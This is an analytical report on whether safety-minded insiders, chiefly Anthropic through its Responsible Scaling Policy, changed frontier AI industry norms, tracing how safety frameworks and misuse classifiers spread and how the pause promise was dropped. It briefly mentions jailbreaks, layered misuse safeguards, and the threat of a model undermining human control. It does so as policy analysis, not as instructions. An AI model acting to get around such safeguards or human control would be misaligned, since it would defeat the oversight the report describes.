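# Have insiders at frontier AI companies changed the industry's safety norms?

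## What would show that insiders had changed an industry's safety norms?

Frontier labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. There are few of them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said that until recently only three to five companies, all American, could build such models.

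Frontier AI companies have adopted several safety practices that began as voluntary. The main four are safety frameworks (published policies on how a company will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results), system cards (safety reports released with a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its dangerous behaviour before others do) and sharing test results with outsiders. Some of the people behind these practices joined or founded AI companies to make the industry safer from within. It is hard to judge whether they have succeeded, because governments, customers and the press were also putting pressure on these companies during the same years.

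### Insiders, policies, norms and laws

An insider is a safety-motivated employee or leader of a frontier lab, or a lab that such people founded and that acts within the industry. The definition includes whole companies because of Anthropic. Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with the colleagues who became his co-founders. He told the Council that they did not feel OpenAI's leadership was taking the dangers seriously. Anthropic therefore counts as an insider in the industry, as do the safety staff within it. Academics, campaigners and officials are outsiders even when they want the same things. An employee who resigns in protest still counts as an insider, because the job gave them their leverage.

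Norms are informal rules that social pressure keeps in place, whether or not they are also law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). They are more than shared habits. *Social Norms* (2011), in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of brushing teeth in the morning, which most people do but would do whatever their neighbours did. It also describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people conform to a norm if they expect others to conform and believe that others think they ought to. A safety norm, likewise, is a practice that companies follow, and expect one another to follow, without a law that forces them to.

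Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework first published in September 2023, is by itself only a company policy, which Anthropic can rewrite. It would have led to a norm if rivals did something similar and thought worse of a lab that did not. A law differs from a norm because it binds a company whatever its rivals do or think.

The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that there is no simple way to change a norm on purpose, as there is with a law or an institutional rule. But new norms can form quickly, and one hypothesis holds that cooperative norms emerge in close-knit groups whose members interact repeatedly. A handful of companies that hire from the same pool of researchers looks rather like such a group, although most of this research concerns people, not firms.

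### The race to the top

Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for the way one company might improve the practices of others. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he described it as trying to "push the other players to do the right thing" by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that it means giving rivals a working example of responsible practices, and then "using market-like forces to induce them" at other companies. He rejected the common misreading that it means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

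Amodei mainly has the market for staff in mind. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Once rivals copy the practice, Anthropic loses its advantage and must find something new to offer. Amodei's example in the interview was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic worked on it for years without using it commercially, and then other companies set up their own teams. He said some were inspired and others were afraid of looking less responsible.

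Amodei has a strong interest in this testimony being true. Amodei also gives no count of such conversations and names no rival that changed course after one. But the account is specific enough to check, because recruiters and managers at the other companies would know whether candidates told them such things and what they did next.

It also includes a larger claim, that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI below what it would be "if we didn't exist". Changing norms is only part of that. Amodei accepts that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. A lab could therefore improve its rivals' safety practices and still increase the overall risk if it also left them less time to work on safety.

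Competition may equally well push companies the other way. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that private companies, which have every incentive to gain market share, may develop models faster than the safeguards for them. It proposes that labs work together on safety research. Amodei agrees that this race to the bottom is real. The aim, he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". The dispute is over which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between practices.

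In a post announcing the third version of its RSP, Anthropic (2026) set out four mechanisms by which it had hoped the policy would work. The policy rested on if-then commitments, under which stated safeguards had to be in place if a model reached a stated capability. Anthropic hoped the policy would act internally as a forcing function, a public target that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. Staff would have to treat safeguards as a condition of training and launching models. Anthropic also hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies, which might in time become industry standards or feed into law.

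Anthropic also hoped that its policy's capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, would build consensus about risks among rivals and governments. If a model could help someone produce a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic would protect its own model and use the evidence to persuade others to act. Higher levels would call for safeguards that one company could not provide alone, such as stopping misuse by a hostile state. Anthropic hoped that by then the dangers would be clear and governments would help coordinate a response.

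These mechanisms call for different evidence. The forcing function could work perfectly at Anthropic without changing any other lab, so its success there would not show that an industry norm had changed. Imitation by rivals bears most directly on that question. Anthropic published this description almost two and a half years after the first RSP, when it already knew how well each mechanism had worked, and it judged the results mixed.

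### How influence could travel

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) named three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic change is imitation, which is most likely when an organisation is unsure of its goals or how to reach them. Normative change comes through professions, as people with the same training carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. All three can affect frontier labs, and only some of that influence would come from insiders.

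A company can imitate another's safety practices just by reading a published document. Staff who change jobs can spread more, including unpublished working habits, from any company to any other.

Employees can also put pressure on their own executives. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) traced their power to the high demand for a limited supply of AI talent. In bargaining, a side is stronger the more it can harm the other by refusing to agree, and the better it can withstand the harm to itself. Employees can stay and argue ("voice") or leave ("exit"), and a credible threat to leave gives their arguments more weight. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, once advised researchers to "vote with their feet" for this reason. Belfield's leading case is Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project. In April 2018, some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's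 involvement, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Because employees' power depends on the scarcity of talent, it would weaken if labs came to need fewer researchers or could replace them more easily.

Companies can also set norms more formally, through shared bodies. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry organisation that identifies best practices, supports research and helps companies, governments and academics share information (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). Amazon and Meta joined later. Members must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their models' risks, and show that they have safety reviews that may delay or suspend a release (Frontier Model Forum, *Membership*). These criteria come close to a written norm, since they state what members expect of one another. But they concern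 admission, and they specify no penalty for a member that later lets its guidelines lapse.

The chemical industry's experience suggests that the lack of a penalty matters. Its American trade association ran a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because opportunism can overcome even a powerful institution's pressure to conform. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that in a sample of 1,500 chemical companies, members had improved their pollution control significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, after allowing for plant size and type of product. Signing the code was therefore poor evidence of good conduct, although the figures do not prove that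 membership slowed improvement, since companies with poor records may have been the keenest to join.

Law is the last route. Anthropic wanted its policy to inform legislation, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish similar frameworks. Insiders may deserve some credit for these laws, but once a law is in force, a company's compliance no longer shows that a norm exists. The useful evidence is what companies did before the law applied and what they still do beyond its requirements.

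### Spread, stalled or hollowed out

A practice has spread when most frontier labs follow it without being legally required to, including labs that weren't founded by safety-minded people. Showing that it has become a norm also requires evidence that rivals, employees or customers object when a lab skips it, and that the lab feels obliged to explain itself. Without that reaction, the practice may be a habit that happens to suit everyone.

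A practice has stalled if the list of labs that have adopted it stays the same through several rounds of new models and the other labs face no visible consequences for not adopting it.

Hollowing out is harder to see, because companies keep publishing policies under the same name while weakening the requirements or no longer meeting them. Detecting it requires comparing successive versions of a policy, and comparing the policy with what the company did when a model was ready for release. A practice can spread and be hollow at the same time, so counting published frameworks is not enough to show that norms have changed.

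Safety processes can become hollow even when everyone acts in good faith. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply to AI companies an idea that came out of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made it look more acceptable. Eventually, those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe, whereas before, those who wanted to go ahead had to prove it was safe. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies could likewise complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. They chose the three disasters they study for the quality of the records, and say the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. The paper is therefore a reason to check more than whether a lab has completed its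 safety processes, but it is weaker evidence that any particular lab has drifted. It also suggests looking at who has to prove what when staff disagree about a release.

### Four tests of cause

Insiders may have had little to do with a practice even if it has clearly spread. The simplest test of their influence is who acted first. Amodei relied on this test at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that Anthropic was the first to release a responsible scaling policy and that the other companies followed within a few months. (He added that Anthropic sometimes follows them.) The test is good for ruling out claims of influence, since a lab cannot have inspired a practice that its rival already had, but much weaker for proving them.

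For example, suppose that in January a government ministry privately tells three labs, A, B and C, that it expects a written testing policy from each by the summer. A is small and has few people to consult, so it publishes in March. B publishes in May and C in June. B and C would have published in the same months without A, but to an outsider they would appear to have followed A's lead.

The second test is how closely, and in which details, the adopter's text or practice resembles the original. Several companies could independently decide to test for help with biological weapons, so a shared unusual feature is stronger evidence. Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and a rival with the same system of levels would probably have got it from Anthropic. General similarity can mislead. Coglianese and Nash (2006) describe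 how chemical companies drew up Responsible Care around the time Congress was debating rules on chemical accidents, and Responsible Care had much in common with those rules.

Amodei's example has a similar weakness. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he described OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, as another product of the race to the top. His reason was that it has much in common with Anthropic's earlier method of training a model on written principles, though he said it also contained things that Anthropic's method lacked. Fridman mentioned that John Schulman, who he believed had worked on the Model Spec, was by then at Anthropic. Schulman's move brought experience from OpenAI to Anthropic, while Amodei was describing influence in the opposite direction.

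The third test is whether companies keep to the practice when it costs them business. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, at a commercial cost. If so, that is evidence of Anthropic's own commitment. An industry norm would also require the companies that adopted the practice to keep to it at their own expense, for example by finishing safety tests before a release even when a competitor has just launched a better model. Recruitment pressure may not achieve this, because job candidates can see whether a company has published a framework but can hardly see whether its testers had two months or two days. It should therefore work best on practices that are visible and inexpensive.

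The hardest and most important test is whether the norms would have changed without the insiders. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks at rival labs do not prove that Anthropic caused them, since shared regulatory pressure could also explain the similarity. Evidence from other industries gives this objection some support. Jennifer Nash, writing on American trade associations, found that environmental codes emerged in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The timing in AI also makes it harder to credit a single leader, because the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum had publicly agreed to work on best practices two months before Anthropic released its RSP.

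No one can rerun the period without Anthropic, and OpenAI is not an independent comparison, because the two companies share a market and a pool of staff. Amodei has called the years since he left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" between two ways of running a lab, but if the race to the top works, Anthropic has been influencing OpenAI all along. Better evidence would come from people at the rival labs who recall why they acted, or from practices that no regulator or customer was asking for. Interpretability may be one such practice, at least in its early years. Influence can also be partial. If lab B had planned a bare statement of principles and added capability thresholds only after reading lab A's policy, then A changed what B promised, even though the ministry was the reason B promised anything.

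## Did safety frameworks spread from one company to the others?

Anthropic's clearest claim to have influenced rivals is about safety frameworks. This claim is fairly easy to check, because companies publish their frameworks and usually date them.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework ties a threat to a decision about a model. In the first version of its RSP, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic did this with ascending AI Safety Levels. Level 3 (ASL-3) was one level above the models of the time. A model could reach it in two ways, one of which was by making catastrophic misuse more likely.

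The threat was someone using a model to cause a disaster on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic started with biological weapons. It then set a capability threshold, under which a model would count as ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of such a disaster compared with access to search engines and textbooks alone. Anthropic left rivals' models out of the comparison so that a dangerous release by another company would not make one by Anthropic acceptable.

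Anthropic would evaluate a model for warning signs during training to find out whether it had reached the threshold. The threshold covered any ability that someone could bring out with further work for less than 1% of the original training cost, because a model that fails at a task in a plain chat may manage it after fine-tuning or with better tools. Anthropic admitted that these evaluations were "fundamentally difficult" and that people still disagreed about the threats.

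A model at ASL-3 needed two sets of safeguards. The first protected its weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to run it. Security had to make theft unlikely by criminals or terrorists and significantly expensive for a state. The second set covered use and included automated detection of misuse, controls on Anthropic's staff, and time limits for responding to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Expert red-teamers also had to test the model for catastrophic risks.

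The last step is the decision. Suppose a new model crosses the biological threshold and its weights are secure, but red-teamers can still get it to help with a weapon. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could keep the model but not release it. If the weights were not secure either, Anthropic would have to pause training. (It dropped this pause commitment when it rewrote the policy in 2026.)

### From one company to twelve

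OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 post on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that both companies had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of the first version. That is accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight.

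At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each company promised to describe how it would measure severe risks, the level at which it would consider them intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

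The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI also signed a few days before it opened.

Most of the signatories took until the deadline to publish their frameworks. *The current state of RSPs*, written more than a year after Anthropic's first policy, named only Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as having something like a responsible scaling policy. Meta published its framework at the beginning of February 2025, almost 17 months after Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 published theirs in the same month.

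METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. It counted twelve in March 2025, and the December edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

In March, METR could include xAI only on the basis of a draft. The draft outlined thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage the safety of xAI's systems, so it committed the company to very little. xAI published a full version in August 2025, six months after the Paris deadline. This version still described procedures that xAI "may utilize", but by then also contained some numerical limits.

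All twelve publishers had signed the Seoul commitments, so eight of the twenty signatories had not published the safety frameworks they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two had partly complied, IBM by summarising its existing AI governance practices and Samsung by publishing a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

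None of the twelve companies that published safety frameworks is Chinese or based in the European Union. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed the Seoul commitments, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave both an F for safety frameworks.

The total was still twelve in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. It may have grown later in the year, but by then new frameworks would have been weaker evidence of a voluntary norm, because laws had begun to require them.

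Safety frameworks spread to all the leading American labs within about 17 months, if xAI's draft counts, and then spread no further for at least a year. The Seoul commitments seem to have had some influence, even though companies faced no penalty for missing the deadline. xAI had little to say about its procedures in February 2025 and could have published nothing, as Mistral did, but it still published a draft.

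### What the frameworks have in common

In August 2024, METR compared the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and found nine elements that they shared. It then looked for those elements in later frameworks. The table shows how many of the twelve companies had each element in their framework.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |
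| Safeguards on the use of a released model | 11 | 12 |
| Accountability, such as board or outside oversight | 10 | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |

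By December 2025, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements. Amazon's lacked only a condition for halting development. Cohere's had four and deals mostly with ordinary business risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

Almost every company adopted the elements that restrict it least. A company can promise to update its policy, or to have some form of oversight, without limiting what it may build. Fewer companies accepted thresholds, thorough testing or conditions for stopping, which could delay a product.

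METR recorded only whether each element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded their quality and found that a company combining all the best practices of its peers would still earn only about half marks.

The companies also define the same danger differently. Most cover biological weapons, and several set the threshold roughly where a model could help a non-expert make one. The 2025 version of Anthropic's framework referred to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI asked whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Amazon asked whether a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

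xAI took another approach. Together with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it built a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and said it would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty of the restricted ones. This measures how often a model refuses and leaves open how much it knows. Under Anthropic's system, a more capable model needs stronger protection. Under xAI's, the same limit applies however capable the model becomes, and a model that could guide someone through a whole attack would pass if it usually declined to.

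The frameworks also cover different threats. G42's covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Meta's covers only those and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's adds large-scale manipulation and the risk that a model could undermine human control. So although nearly all the companies share the basic design, a model that triggers safeguards at one might not trigger any at another.

### Who caused the spread?

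Anthropic published first, but METR, then called ARC Evals, had already been developing the idea and consulting several parties about it. METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week after Anthropic's policy. It credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. When Anthropic (2023) announced its RSP, it recognised ARC Evals' leadership in "originating and spearheading" the broader framework and said that this had inspired its own approach.

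These outsiders had close ties to the labs. Christiano had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and Karnofsky later led the development of the third version of Anthropic's policy. But in 2023 they were working outside the labs and wanted more than one company to adopt the idea. METR wrote that it was realistic to hope that several developers would have a reasonably strong RSP within a few months. If METR was also talking to OpenAI, OpenAI could have produced a framework that winter without prompting from Anthropic.

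METR also designed the idea to appeal widely. People who thought AI extremely dangerous could support it because companies would promise to halt if dangerous abilities appeared, and people who thought it too early to worry could accept it because nothing would happen until then. A sceptical executive could sign up in 2023 or 2024 without giving up much immediately. That may explain the spread of the frameworks just as well as pressure from competitors does.

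The British government was involved almost from the start. In September 2023, the month of Anthropic's RSP, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, starting with "responsible capability scaling". Under this heading, companies would do roughly what a safety framework does, which is to decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify if they found them, and what level of dangerous capability would make them slow down or pause.

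Seven companies replied: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) dates Anthropic's reply to 5 October, when the company could already cite its new policy. According to AGORA's summary of *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI's reply of 26 October described, among other things, the development of a Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was therefore working on its framework within six weeks of Anthropic's announcement, while a government was asking for one. It could have been responding to Anthropic, the government or METR.

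By October 2023, officials, METR and Anthropic were all drawing on one another. When the UK published the replies, it called responsible capability scaling "something several are already putting into action", and its wording is close to METR's and Anthropic's. METR's post cited a speech by Donelan and a press release from a California state senator as existing discussions of responsible scaling. Anthropic said its first policy was in the spirit of emerging government proposals as well as METR's work. The public dates don't show who influenced whom first.

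The cause is clearer for the later adopters. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others had known about Anthropic's policy for over a year without publishing an equivalent, then published their own within weeks of a summit deadline set by two governments. If competition for staff or customers had been the main cause, their frameworks would probably have appeared at scattered dates, so the deadline explains the timing much better. OpenAI (2025) likewise presented its framework, just before the Paris summit, as part of its progress on the commitments it had made at Bletchley and Seoul.

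Anthropic could still have shaped what the governments asked for. By May 2024 it and OpenAI had working frameworks, and the Seoul commitments had the same basic structure, including the promise not to release a model whose risks a company could not reduce. Officials would have found it harder to get sixteen companies to sign if none had already written such a framework. This is a real form of influence, but it reached most of the industry through governments.

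The other companies that adopted frameworks give Anthropic little credit. In the Seoul announcement, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the kind of practice the commitments would promote. Amazon's general counsel called the commitments the culmination of a "multi-year effort" to set global norms. None of the rivals quoted there mentioned Anthropic, but few companies would credit a competitor in a government press release. xAI's full framework does name Anthropic, as the source of a test for flattery in models, which is unrelated to thresholds or safeguards. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but they do not say which companies.

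Judging by the frameworks' vocabulary alone, the later adopters seem to have borrowed at least as much from OpenAI and Google DeepMind as from Anthropic. None of the thresholds METR quotes from the other eleven companies uses AI Safety Levels, the most distinctive feature of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's first framework graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft, its close business partner, later used the same four grades. Google DeepMind called its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds".

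Anthropic's and Magic's policies share one distinctive phrase. Both have a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and both describe it as a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective" scaling, with Magic adding the word "compute" before "scaling". The two companies are unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently, but both may have got it from METR, which offers companies example drafts and help with writing their policies.

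This evidence supports a smaller claim than Anthropic's. Anthropic showed that a leading lab could adopt METR's idea, and it probably made OpenAI and Google DeepMind act sooner or promise more. The government deadline was the main reason the number of frameworks grew from three to twelve.

### Did practice spread as well as paper?

Whether companies built the safeguards is a better test than whether they published a framework. The clearest case is the classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. This is a separate, smaller model that checks what the user types and what the main model writes, and stops the exchange if it detects dangerous content. It can catch a request that has already tricked the main model into answering.

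Anthropic was using a general classifier to spot harmful prompts and answers as early as 2023. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it developed more accurate classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. In the 2026 post, it said that "some companies" had since introduced similar classifiers, and counted this as a success of its policy. It did not say which companies or when.

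OpenAI is the strongest example. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic added classifiers of this kind, OpenAI did the same when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the product as having reached the "High" biological threshold in its own framework, so it could not release the product without safeguards.

The short gap of two months does not show that OpenAI was copying Anthropic. METR notes that OpenAI had already found that an earlier product, deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats before safeguards were added. OpenAI would soon have needed stronger protection under its own rules, whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI's case is good evidence that the practice spread, since a second company's if-then commitment led to a working safeguard. Any credit to Anthropic is indirect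 and depends on how much it had influenced OpenAI's framework.

The evidence is thinner at xAI. The company wrote in its full framework that it had identified steps in the development of chemical and biological weapons where it could enforce limits, but that it relied on its models' basic refusals for cyberattacks. It had evidently done something specific about biology, but its one-in-twenty limit would allow a model to answer a few restricted questions in every hundred, while Anthropic's 2023 standard was that red-teamers should find no risk of catastrophe.

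Developers that release their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, cannot adopt the practice in the same form. A classifier protects a model only while the company runs the model on its own servers, because anyone with the weights can run a copy without the classifier. These developers would have to rely on other methods, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, or keep the weights private.

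Classifiers have therefore spread less widely than frameworks. All twelve companies in METR's December comparison promised some safeguards on how people use their models, but far fewer have visibly built classifiers. Cost may explain part of the difference, though Anthropic reported that it could put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It was much less confident that it could do the same with the protections more capable models would need. In its 2026 policy, it promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund urged other companies to make the same promise.

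## What did Anthropic's policy change inside the company, and why was the promise to pause dropped?

Anthropic's RSP is the best case for studying whether a published framework changes what a company does. The company has kept it longer than any rival has kept a framework, Anthropic publishes a history of its revisions, and the person who led the 2026 rewrite explained his reasons at length.

That person is Holden Karnofsky. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after it took effect, and joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on it. He is also an interested party, because he was defending his own project and his employer's decision, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. His account includes failures as well as successes, but the failures also supported his argument that the old policy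 had to change.

### What the policy made people do

The clearest effect was on jailbreaks. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models now resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something very much like the RSP. Anthropic published a plan for these ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024 and activated them in May 2025.

In that plan, Anthropic described four layers of protection. Under access controls, Anthropic would vet partners who had a good reason to need looser settings. Real-time classifiers would update their score as the model wrote its answer. Slower checks would review conversations afterwards, perhaps with a small model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, a rapid-response procedure would find and patch new jailbreaks.

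Karnofsky says researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the RSP pressured them to. He gives the policy at least as much credit for coordinating the work. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them running quickly and cheaply, and refit them after each change. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decided who got an exemption. Companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same checks.

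The people doing this work answered to different managers, had other priorities and did not all agree about what was dangerous. If some had treated it as optional, jailbreaks would have got through the gaps they left. The policy gave them a common goal. It also gave one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of meeting the departments regularly and following the many decisions that could affect that goal.

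Publishing the results also created some pressure. When Anthropic activated the safeguards, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says the company learned where its defences were weakest by gathering the information in one place. Since then, when colleagues have considered exempting a customer or changing a classifier, someone has often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

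We can't know what Anthropic would have done without an RSP, but the dates fit Karnofsky's account, since the public plan came seven months before the safeguards. Commercial motives explain the work less well, because classifiers cost money to run and annoy some customers. Still, any AI company would also fear being blamed for a biological attack. Karnofsky is unsure that the result justified the effort, and suggests that moderate resistance to jailbreaks on many subjects might have been worth more than high resistance on a few.

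The ASL-3 security standard had mixed results. It led Anthropic to expand its security work, concentrate on protecting model weights and limit how fast data could leave its systems. Weights are very large files, so the limit makes stealing them slower and easier to catch. Karnofsky thinks the expansion was good. He is less sure about the focus on weights and the data limit, because the same effort might have protected the company against a wider range of threats. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. It could be read as an achievable but not very ambitious goal, or as an ambitious one that Karnofsky thinks was out of reach.

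Anthropic narrowed this standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. An amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but employees with access are an obvious route to the weights, and a standard puts less pressure on a company that can change it just before having to meet it.

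Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also found that some evaluations had left out basic ways of bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. That lapse was more serious than the delay, because a test that understates a model's ability may fail to show that the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It disclosed them itself, and an outsider could hardly have discovered them otherwise.

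### The promise and its escape clause

Until 2026, Anthropic publicly promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards could not keep the risk acceptable. The policy always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it.

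The 2024 version applied to much more ordinary circumstances. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund note that this clause, which was in a footnote, made all the commitments conditional in principle. Several competitors were only months behind, so Anthropic could probably have used the clause the first time that pausing would have put it at a disadvantage.

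The table lists the versions up to the end of May 2026.

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced if-then commitments and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Extended the testing interval and widened the escape clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two |
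| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause and introduced Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and its own freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

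### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic promises mainly to keep the ASL-3 protections it already has. The old policy required it to protect the weights of more capable models against theft by states, but this is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but does not promise to follow them alone.

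If Anthropic's next model were valuable enough for a foreign intelligence service to want to steal it, and no rival had defences against such a theft, the new policy would let Anthropic go ahead without them too. Its next Risk Report would have to discuss the gap between its security and what it recommends. The old policy would have required Anthropic to build the defences, pause or invoke the escape clause.

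Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all its public models, and any internal models that it decides pose significant additional risks. They overlap with system cards but also give an overall judgement of the risk and the company's reasons for going ahead. Those reasons may sometimes include the argument that Anthropic adds little to the existing danger. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must approve each report. Anthropic was still producing these reports in August 2026, the date of a redacted one that Amodei linked to in his first essay on pacing.

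The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on. It is not binding, although the company says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. One goal is to develop a red-teaming method that finds more than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme have found combined. Another is to keep a central record of all critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two goals by launching research projects on unconventional forms of security and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These were among the easier goals, since they required starting some projects and finishing a document. Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects.

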